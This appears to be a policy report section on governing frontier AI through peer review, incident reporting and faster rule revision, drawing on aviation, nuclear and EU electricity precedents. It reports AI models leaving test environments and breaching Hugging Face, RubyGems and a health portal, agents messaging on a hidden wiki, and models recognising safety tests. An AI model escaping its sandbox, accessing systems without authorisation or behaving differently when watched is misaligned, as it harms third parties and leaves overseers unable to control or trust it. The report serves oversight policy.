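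Each company learned how its models performed on tests it had not designed. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model three weeks before the results appeared, so the exchange probably explains little of the improvement. Neither company had to justify its choices to the other or commit to a correction. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a tool for automated safety audits, after trying it on 14 models from several developers. Anyone can use such a tool to compare public models without their developers' permission, but they can't use it to learn why a developer chose one safeguard over another.

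Reviews of developers' risk reports come closer to dynamic accountability, because the reviewer examines an argument as well as a model. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its users' work. METR agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak, partly because the model might have recognised the safety tests. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic revised its draft risk report after METR commented on it. In October 2026 METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

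In most of these cases, a specific, fixable fault led to a quick change. There is much less evidence that reviewers have persuaded a developer to change its safety framework or delay a release.

### Obstacles to peer review among developers

The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regions, so an engineer from Ohio could teach a plant in Georgia to maintain its pumps without her employer losing a customer. Some utilities now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information, under a rule against using it for competitive advantage. AI developers treat their training methods as trade secrets because the methods that make a model safer may also make it more useful. Details of a weak safeguard could also help an attacker as well as a rival. A reviewer bound to secrecy can read the full argument and state publicly whether the omitted parts change the conclusion, but other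 developers then learn little from the review.

Competition law makes it riskier to act on a review than to conduct one. Two companies can usually publish tests of each other's models without breaking it. If they also agreed not to release models that failed, a court might treat this as an agreement between rivals to restrict supply. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance which agreements they accept. In 2014 American competition authorities did this for companies sharing information about cyber threats, saying that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to cause legal trouble.

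Frontier AI also has few peer reviewers to choose from, whereas INPO can pick one from a plant that handles a particular task especially well. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google review one another, every reviewer works for a direct competitor that will soon be under review itself. Such reviewers may go easy on each other, or exaggerate faults to embarrass a rival. Three companies are also too few to show which of their many differences made a model safer.

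The developers do not seem to be hostages of one another in Rees's sense either. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the leading developers kept releasing new models through the autumn. A worse accident might convince them that they share a fate. The nuclear industry learned this from an accident that killed nobody, but an accident that taught AI developers the same lesson might kill people.

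Independent evaluators avoid some of these conflicts but usually depend on the developer for access. A company can decide what they see and for how long, and it may not invite back a group that criticises it harshly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on developers. So would Kaplan's proposal to place independent evaluators inside the companies, provided the companies didn't choose them.

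Apollo also found that the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because good behaviour under those conditions would have meant little, and more time might not have solved this problem. Staff at a nuclear plant may also be more careful while visitors are watching, but INPO can check its impressions against months of operating records. Reviewers of AI could likewise study logs of models in ordinary use, provided that people can still interpret them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

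## Learning from incidents and near misses

Peer reviewers can miss a serious flaw, as they did at Davis-Besse. Incident reporting starts from something that has already gone wrong, and it is the part of experimentalism best suited to dangerous industries. A city can try two ways of running its buses and compare the results, but an airline cannot safely do the same with landing procedures. It can instead study flights that nearly crashed. These near misses serve as unplanned trials and can expose a flaw before it kills anyone.

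Near misses are also much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, an industry with one accident every ten years would have 30 near misses a year to learn from.

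### How aviation collects near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The approach chart and the controller's instructions had left it unclear how low the plane could safely fly. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

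To learn from a near miss, people have to detect it, report it, find its root cause, tell others who face the same danger, and change their practice. United's crew and managers had done all of this within their own company, but nobody told TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, clarified the rules for such approaches only after the crash.

The FAA then set up a national reporting programme, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts read them, call the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove names and other identifying facts. They send urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the problem, and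 publish many of the anonymised reports in a searchable database.

The FAA promises not to use these reports as evidence against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the reporter filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has no other recent violation. A pilot who accidentally strays from her assigned altitude therefore has a personal reason to report it promptly.

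According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. This is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes under the right protection, but weaker evidence of how many crashes the system has prevented, because radar, cockpit warning systems and pilot training improved over the same period. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about an airport could mean either that it has become more dangerous or that more pilots have begun to report.

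The model has not transferred easily. NASA runs a similar programme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

### What AI developers must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information about these incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

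The difficulty lies in what counts as serious. The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of trained weights, from an AI system, which is a product built around one. As Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, explains, the drafters originally regulated only systems and added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared, but did not adapt the definition of a serious incident. It still refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

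- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A cyberattack by a model may lead to none of these, especially if "property" means physical objects, as Herbosch thinks it does in this context. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice counts them too. A developer that has signed the code must report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cybersecurity breach within five, in a death within ten, and in other serious harm within 15. The first report can be brief, with more detail added as the investigation proceeds.

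The guidelines and the Code cannot bind a court, but they have practical force because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has said it will follow its own guidelines.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. There are four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury;
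- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and applying it requires the developer to make a difficult judgement about risk. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer might not have to tell California until someone got hurt. The law shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the incident falls into one of the four categories. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the New York and Illinois laws, neither yet in force, set shorter normal deadlines but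 use essentially the same definition. There is no clear federal duty to report.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating several of its models when they left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

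OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It notified Hugging Face and publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. It also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. The exact date is uncertain, but an unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, cites a Commission official as saying that OpenAI did so before the incident became public. If so, OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline comfortably.

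Whether OpenAI had to report the incident is disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the reporting duty. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a test becomes a real-world one when a model escapes from it.

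Herbosch argues that the duty did apply. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the incident was under way, was also involved. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, so Sol's involvement could have triggered the duty, and a useful report would have to include the unreleased model. This is a reasonable way to serve the law's purpose, but it depends on a coincidence of timing. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for reporting nothing.

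In the United States, OpenAI had no clear duty to report the incident to anyone. Nobody died or was injured, so only California's category on deception might have applied. Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI model so far has clearly met the state's threshold.

After receiving an incident report, the AI Office sought more information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information, using enforcement powers it had held only since 2 August (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Its questions to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation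 and how they monitor the use of their models.

OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate separately. It also paused some training and extended its monitoring. All five steps happened in this case, although the detection came late. A team at OpenAI had noticed a warning sign in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know its significance.

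### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems, a site where programmers share software written in the Ruby language, had suffered a similar incident two months earlier. On 12 May it suspended new registrations for four days, and it later removed more than 500 malicious files. Its staff announced that they were under attack but did not identify the source. In September three independent researchers traced the activity to OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used the site but said they had done so only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. OpenAI could not confirm the researchers' allegation that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

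A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The public record does not show whether the company chose not to report. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, writes that OpenAI either could not find the incident in its own records, even after the Hugging Face attack, or knew about it and did not tell RubyGems.

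A stricter duty to report would help if OpenAI knew, but a company can't report what it has not noticed. Outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent two months exchanging messages on a disused German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a regime is obviously weak if it relies on the developer noticing first. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

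The RubyGems incident was the kind of smaller failure that incident reporting is meant to catch. If OpenAI had investigated it in May and shared what it found, the company might have tightened its test environments before July, and other developers, some of which had incidents of their own, might have checked theirs. Besides the Anthropic incidents, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and adopted a framework for disclosing such events sooner.

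### Proposals for better reporting

Companies in other fields have exploited narrow or vague definitions. Wei and Heim describe a study of American state laws on data breaches, some of which exempted thefts of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by about 13%. American carmakers likewise denied that certain faults were safety defects, and one later recalled cars for the faults it had disputed.

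The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, would base California's definition on observable events. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would also have to report near misses and anything else they believed mattered to public safety or national security. LawAI made these proposals after California's governor ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including an updated definition.

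LawAI also proposes changes to the other steps:

- **Detection:** developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for finding incidents, so that they could not avoid the duty by failing to look.
- **Coverage:** the duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training and those below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **Investigation:** the emergency services office could demand records and testimony, bring in outside experts and examine the systems involved. At present a developer need only supply a few facts and a short description.
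- **Warning others:** the office could send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness and publish anonymised findings. Existing law lets it share reports with other parts of government but not with other developers.
- **Revision:** the office could add new categories of incident without waiting for the legislature.

Together these changes would bring California much closer to the experimentalist cycle, since a report could lead to a warning for other companies and then to a new rule. LawAI would also require large developers to report on risks quarterly, and to update the report within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially, so officials would hear about some dangers before an incident occurred.

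Herbosch recommends that the EU's AI Office confirm that attacks by models count as serious incidents and clarify when near misses do. He would also extend reporting to unreleased models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though he doubts that the current AI Act clearly allows this.

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine American industries. They identify seven choices in designing such a system: its purpose, who reports to whom, what type of incident to include, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The purpose affects most of the other choices. A system for holding companies responsible usually requires reports of serious harm and sends them to a regulator that can punish companies. A system for learning usually invites voluntary reports of smaller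 failures, protects those who report, and works best under an agency that cannot punish them. Few systems do both well, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need more than one.

LawAI's proposal partly combines the two purposes. The emergency services office would collect reports of both near misses and serious incidents, and a developer might worry that a frank account of a near miss would reach the attorney general, who enforces the law. A separate voluntary channel for employees, run by a body that cannot punish anyone, might attract more candid reports. But Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's system would fit AI without changes. Airline staff have strong unions that helped run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, whereas AI researchers have almost no unions, and AI developers compete over the technical details a good report would need.

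### Over-reporting, liability and secrecy

A broad definition can produce more reports than officials can use. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and bypass a control in one in 100,000. The developer would have to report 36,500 events a year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the office's safety unit at just over 40 people in 2026, so each would have about 900 reports a year from one company, most of them trivial. The Commission said in July that it was adding 38 staff to the AI Office, but hiring alone could not keep up with the growing use of agents. Developers could report minor events as monthly totals and give full accounts only of new kinds of failure or those that affected outsiders. Someone would have to check how developers sorted the events, because the most important near miss may look minor at first, as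 the warning sign at OpenAI did in May.

Fear of liability discourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would report more incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records. The EU does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI faced an investigation despite its report on Hugging Face, and other companies may decide that silence is safer.

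Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could presume good faith from developers that report all their incidents, and focus on monitoring rather than penalizing them. A full exemption from penalties would be harder to justify. Aviation's promise protects individuals who would otherwise hide honest mistakes. A company can decide how much to spend on preventing mistakes, and it would have less reason to spend if it could escape all penalties by reporting them. One compromise would be to waive penalties for near misses that a company reported promptly, keep liability for actual harm, and punish concealment most severely.

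The last drawback is secrecy, which can make people more willing to report but also reduces what others learn. Aviation handles this by removing names, which works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, so a reader could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. A detailed account of how a model escaped could also help attackers, or help other developers' models escape if it ended up in their training data. Confidential alerts to developers would reduce both dangers, but the public would then have to trust officials to publish enough for outsiders to judge whether a company had fixed the problem.

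### When small failures resemble large ones

Even honest and complete incident reports help prevent a large failure only if smaller failures that resemble it happen first. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe, but preventing slips and falls does not stop a tower from overflowing. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later criticised the company for relying on the injury rate.

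The Hugging Face incident resembles a larger danger, that a more capable model could escape from a test and attack a hospital or an electricity grid. Better isolation and monitoring would reduce the risk of both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Near misses teach developers less about the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can count the dangerous requests that its safeguards block, but it learns little from them about a skilled user whose questions look like ordinary research. If the safeguards miss such a user, the first visible sign could be an outbreak.

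The warning may also come too late or not at all. The TWA crew flew the same approach to Dulles as the United crew had, but AI developers replace their models several times a year, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessors could not. A model that is better at evading its monitors will also leave fewer near misses to report, so a fall in reports could mean that models have become safer or that people have become worse at detecting near misses.

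## Revising the rules as fast as capabilities change

Incident reports and peer reviews protect people only if someone changes a rule or practice in response. Revision is the fourth step of the experimentalist cycle, and the doubt about speed applies most directly to it. If officials take a year to change a rule, the new version may fit models that developers have already retired.

### What officials can revise, and how quickly

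According to Sabel and Zeitlin, the participants in an experimentalist regime can revise its goals, measures, procedures and membership, bringing in others whose views they come to see as indispensable. They treat any agreement as provisional but use it to make decisions that cannot wait. Officials can enforce a rule even while those subject to it argue that it is wrong.

With frontier AI, the goal of preventing catastrophes should rarely need to change. Measures become outdated faster, as Anthropic's disclosure about training compute showed. Definitions determine which companies and events a law covers, and they can fail suddenly. California's goal still looked sensible after the Hugging Face incident, but its definition of a critical safety incident probably didn't cover what happened. The lowest level is guidance, in which officials explain how they currently interpret the other three.

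How quickly officials can make a change depends largely on its legal form. The table ranks the main routes from fastest to slowest. A delegated act is a binding rule that the European Commission makes using a power that an existing law gives it.

| Route | Who decides | Time needed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | An agency or the Commission alone | About three months from consultation to publication for the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | Does not bind courts |
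| Code of practice | Outside experts draft it with companies and others, and the Commission approves it | Just over nine months for the Code of Practice | Voluntary |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | Drafting, then three to six months for objections | Binding |
| US agency rule | The agency, after public comment | Often more than a year | Binding |
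| Statute | The legislature | Almost 12 months from introduction to taking effect for SB 53, and 39 months from proposal to entry into force for the AI Act | Binding |

The ranking has exceptions. A determined legislature can act faster than a slow agency, as California did when it passed SB 53 in less time than many federal agencies take to write a rule. A company can move faster than either. Anthropic's safety policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, while the definitions in SB 53 stayed the same. Experimentalists want local units to move first because they treat a departure from the rule as a trial. But a rolling rule regime also needs a centre to review each departure, and a centre that can act only once a year will fall behind.

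### The American case for guidance

Kessler and Sabel make the fullest argument for relying on guidance, the fastest route to revision, which they call "the kind of law that uncertainty admits." They write about American agencies in general and do not discuss AI. A federal agency normally makes or amends a binding rule by publishing a proposal with its evidence, inviting comments and responding to them. It can issue or change guidance with little formality, because guidance only announces how the agency currently intends to use its powers. The agency is supposed to consider fairly any alternative a company proposes, and to give reasons when it departs from its own guidance.

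Suppose an agency had advised developers in May 2026 to disconnect their test environments from the internet. A company that needed a connection could have proposed a closely monitored one. If the agency accepted, it could have offered the same option to every developer, and after the July incident it could have tightened the conditions within weeks.

American agencies already rely heavily on guidance. Kessler and Sabel cite the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo's rough estimate that agencies produce 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages of guidance as of regulations. Parrillo also found that some officials apply guidance too loosely, changing policy to please a favoured group, and that others apply it too rigidly, so that companies have to obey it as if it were law.

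Lawyers raise three related objections to guidance. They say agencies use it to make law while avoiding public comment, a concern Justice Elena Kagan described as "an end run" in a 2014 Supreme Court hearing. Companies also find guidance hard to challenge afterwards, because courts usually wait for a final decision and guidance is never final. And when courts deferred to an agency's reading of a law, they could protect an interpretation that nobody outside the agency had examined.

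A problem of democratic authority underlies these objections. When officials face uncertainty, they work out much of the framework for their decisions with companies and the public, which weakens its connection to anything voters approved. Kessler and Sabel acknowledge this problem.

Kessler and Sabel's remedy is to let courts review guidance early, but to confine judges mainly to the agency's reasoning, including its explanation for any change of course. The agency could use guidance unless a statute expressly required public comment. Kessler and Sabel admit that this relies on officials acting in good faith most of the time. Agencies would also have to reorganise, because the staff who enforce rules often work apart from those who write them, so the writers don't hear when a rule has stopped making sense.

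American law has since moved partly in their direction. They had proposed replacing *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, with an older test that gives weight to well-reasoned readings. The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but it left judges to decide for themselves which reading is best and indicated that an agency's view deserves particular respect if it dates from around the time of the statute and has remained consistent. An agency that revises its view every few months would find it harder to earn that respect. The Court left legislatures free to give agencies discretion expressly, so a legislature that wants officials to keep a definition up to date should say so in the statute.

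California law restricts guidance further by forbidding agencies to enforce "underground regulations", lawyers' term for general guidelines that the agencies should have adopted as regulations. The European Commission can use guidance more freely, as it has done with its guidelines on reporting cybersecurity breaches.

### Whether revision lasts

Revision might also end because it succeeds. If trials reveal a good solution, officials can write it into detailed rules, and nobody has a reason to continue the cycle. Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021) examined this possibility in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, which follows EU electricity regulation from the 1990s.

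One problem in that industry was how to share the limited capacity of the cables connecting countries. Some operators auctioned the right to use a cable separately from the electricity itself. In 2006 France, Belgium and the Netherlands instead linked their power exchanges, so that a single calculation matched buyers and sellers across borders and allocated cable capacity at the same time. Other countries adopted this method, and the EU made it binding in 2015.

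Rangoni and Zeitlin found that the EU kept revising its electricity rules even as they became more detailed. Solving one problem exposed others, and the growth of wind and solar power made old assumptions about the grid unreliable. The network codes, which are detailed technical rules, are binding, but interested parties can propose amendments.

This is good evidence that binding rules can stay open to revision, though it covers only one sector and comes from one of the theory's founders. The evidence on speed is less encouraging. The EU's energy regulators recommended a major revision of the 2015 rules in December 2021, and three years later the Commission still had not adopted it. Power lines last for decades, so such a delay matters less in electricity than it would in AI governance.

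### Review clauses in force

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets several timetables:

- Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.
- By August 2028, and every four years afterwards, it must evaluate matters such as supervision and transparency. A review of the whole Act follows in 2029, also on a four-year cycle.
- The Commission can use delegated acts to change the threshold of 10^25 operations, or to add other indicators, as technology develops.
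- The AI Office must encourage revision of codes of practice "as appropriate", with no fixed date.

The Code of Practice mostly makes companies revise their own documents. A developer must review its framework every year and update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

SB 53 likewise requires companies to review their frameworks annually and to send the state a summary of risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state's own review is narrower. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, explains that from 1 January 2027 California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The emergency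 services office and the attorney general must also begin summarizing incidents and whistleblower reports each year.

The technology department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power and a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, updating the compute threshold requires a new statute. The three definitions under annual review do not include "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the review need not consider the definition that the July incident showed to be too narrow.

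### Evidence and pressure in the EU's amendments

The EU has already revised the AI Act, though without using these timetables. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments in a package called the digital omnibus, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached agreement in May 2026. The agreement postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

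The Commission had evidence for a delay, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. But this evidence was about whether companies and governments were ready for the rules. Nobody could have learned from experience whether the postponed duties were too strict, because they had not yet applied to anyone. Meanwhile, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause, and the American government was pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The evidence justified some delay, and the pressure helps explain why the EU granted it so quickly.

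In another part of the package, legislators came closer to learning from results. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that make such images and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, about 11 months later. The lag might have been longer if a suitable bill had not already been under negotiation.

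For frontier developers, the amendments left the basic duties and the compute threshold in place.

### The arithmetic of the review lag

If a capability doubles every *d* months and the review lag is *L* months, then by the time the revised rule takes effect the capability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The best-known estimate of *d* comes from time horizons. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. The most capable public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

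The estimated doubling time has fallen. In January, METR (2026) put it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, based on models released since 2023, and at about 6.5 months over the whole period it had studied. The table shows how much the choice between these two estimates matters.

| Review lag | Growth if *d* = 6.5 months | Growth if *d* = 4.3 months | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
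| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 13 times | 48 times | 100 times |

At the latest rate, officials who wanted a revised rule in force before the next doubling would have less than 3.6 months to notice the change, gather evidence, draft the rule and adopt it. If they could tolerate a fourfold increase, they would have 7.2 months. Guidance is the only route in the earlier table that reliably meets the 3.6-month deadline.

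Fixed review dates add to the lag. If reviews take place once a year and each leads to a new rule three months later, the next review comes six months after a change in capabilities on average, for a total lag of nine months and 5.7-fold growth. If the change comes just after a review, the total lag is 15 months and the growth is about 18-fold.

California's schedule is slower. Suppose a new training method makes the definition of a frontier model obsolete in January 2027, just after the technology department's first report. The next report would be due by January 2028. If the legislature passed a bill that year through its ordinary procedure, the new definition would take effect in January 2029. By then, time horizons would have grown about a hundredfold.

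A time horizon measures success on tasks that people can score, and half the attempts at that length still fail. It provides little evidence about whether a model could help someone cultivate a virus or would try to evade its monitors, so these figures do not mean that AI would become a hundred times more dangerous. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that models did worse on work requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

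A shortage of computing power might slow the trend, but it could also speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR study that found capabilities at Anthropic advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of that acceleration. If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, a one-year lag would allow about a hundredfold growth instead of tenfold.

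Rules also become outdated at different rates. A single new training method can make a compute threshold obsolete, while a duty to report a cyberattack within 15 days makes as much sense for a model with a 27-hour time horizon as for one with a one-hour horizon. But the intervals in procedural rules can still become too long if progress speeds up. When time horizons doubled every 6.5 months, they grew by a factor of 3.6 between annual reviews. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, companies and officials would have to hold a review every six and a half months to keep the growth between reviews at that level.

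### California after the July incident

California's response to the incidents of 2026 is an example of a review lag. The lag began on 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. In early September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. One created a system for certifying independent organisations to assess AI models, and the other created a state registry of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced the certification bill in early 2025, so it was ready to sign when public concern rose.

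On 18 September Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the independent organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete preparatory work under the other new law. The agency also had until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It had to consider placing independent assessors inside developers' laboratories, requiring outside verification of safety frameworks, creating a verified "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent losses of control.

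The order directed state officials and placed no new duty on any developer. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch. Some of the delay was therefore not caused by slow learning, since legislators had passed a version of the proposal almost two years before the incident and the governor had rejected it. Better incident reports might have changed his mind sooner, but a faster review procedure alone would not have.

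Newsom named a group of experts on 23 September, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The state published its recommendations on 18 November, though none was yet law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them: minimum standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and use, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

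On 1 December Newsom said he planned to issue another order the following week that would let agencies start administrative work on bills that had not yet passed. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), a CalMatters news story, reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom hoped they would pass in a special session so that they could take effect immediately. But the new legislature would be sworn in on 7 December, and the decision was likely to fall to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra had called the recommendations a starting point and promised to move quickly.

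The state took two months to start a formal review and four to finish it, which is fast for a government. By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's acknowledgement, developers still had no new duties in force as a result, and at METR's latest rate time horizons would have grown about 2.4 times. If the legislature passed an urgent law, which normally takes a two-thirds vote in each house, by late March 2027, eight months would have passed since the acknowledgement and time horizons would have grown nearly fivefold. A bill passed by the ordinary route in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when time horizons would have grown about 28 times.

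### Ways to shorten the lag

Governments could require a review whenever a model crosses an agreed capability level or an incident reveals a new kind of failure, instead of on a fixed date. Officials would not have to wait for the next annual review to begin, though they would still need time to complete each one. If every doubling in time horizons triggered a review, more than three would start each year at the current rate, so if each lasted six months, officials would always be conducting at least one. They would also need a measure that developers could not easily distort, which is hard to find.

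Governments can save more time by writing the next rule in advance. A government could decide now which safeguards will apply when models reach a given capability level, as developers do with their capability tiers under the Code of Practice. The rule would then take effect as soon as independent tests showed that a model had reached that level. But officials would be choosing safeguards for models they had never seen, and a bad rule might apply until they corrected it.

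A legislature can also give officials standing power to update definitions, as the AI Act does for its compute threshold. American drug law, for example, has let the federal government ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, without the full procedure, since 1984. Chemists responded by altering banned molecules slightly, so officials always had another substance to ban. In 2018 the government stopped pursuing variants of the opioid fentanyl one at a time and temporarily banned the whole class. Congress made that ban permanent in 2025. The power sped up revision, but updating narrow definitions quickly achieved less than officials wanted until they broadened them. AI developers could similarly adjust a training method to stay just outside a technical threshold.

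Companies can fairly object to such powers, because an official could greatly expand a law without a vote. The EU's procedure for delegated acts offers a compromise in which the Commission drafts the change and elected legislators can veto it. California's legislature could accept a similar arrangement more easily than the unrestricted power it removed from SB 53, although the veto period would delay each revision.

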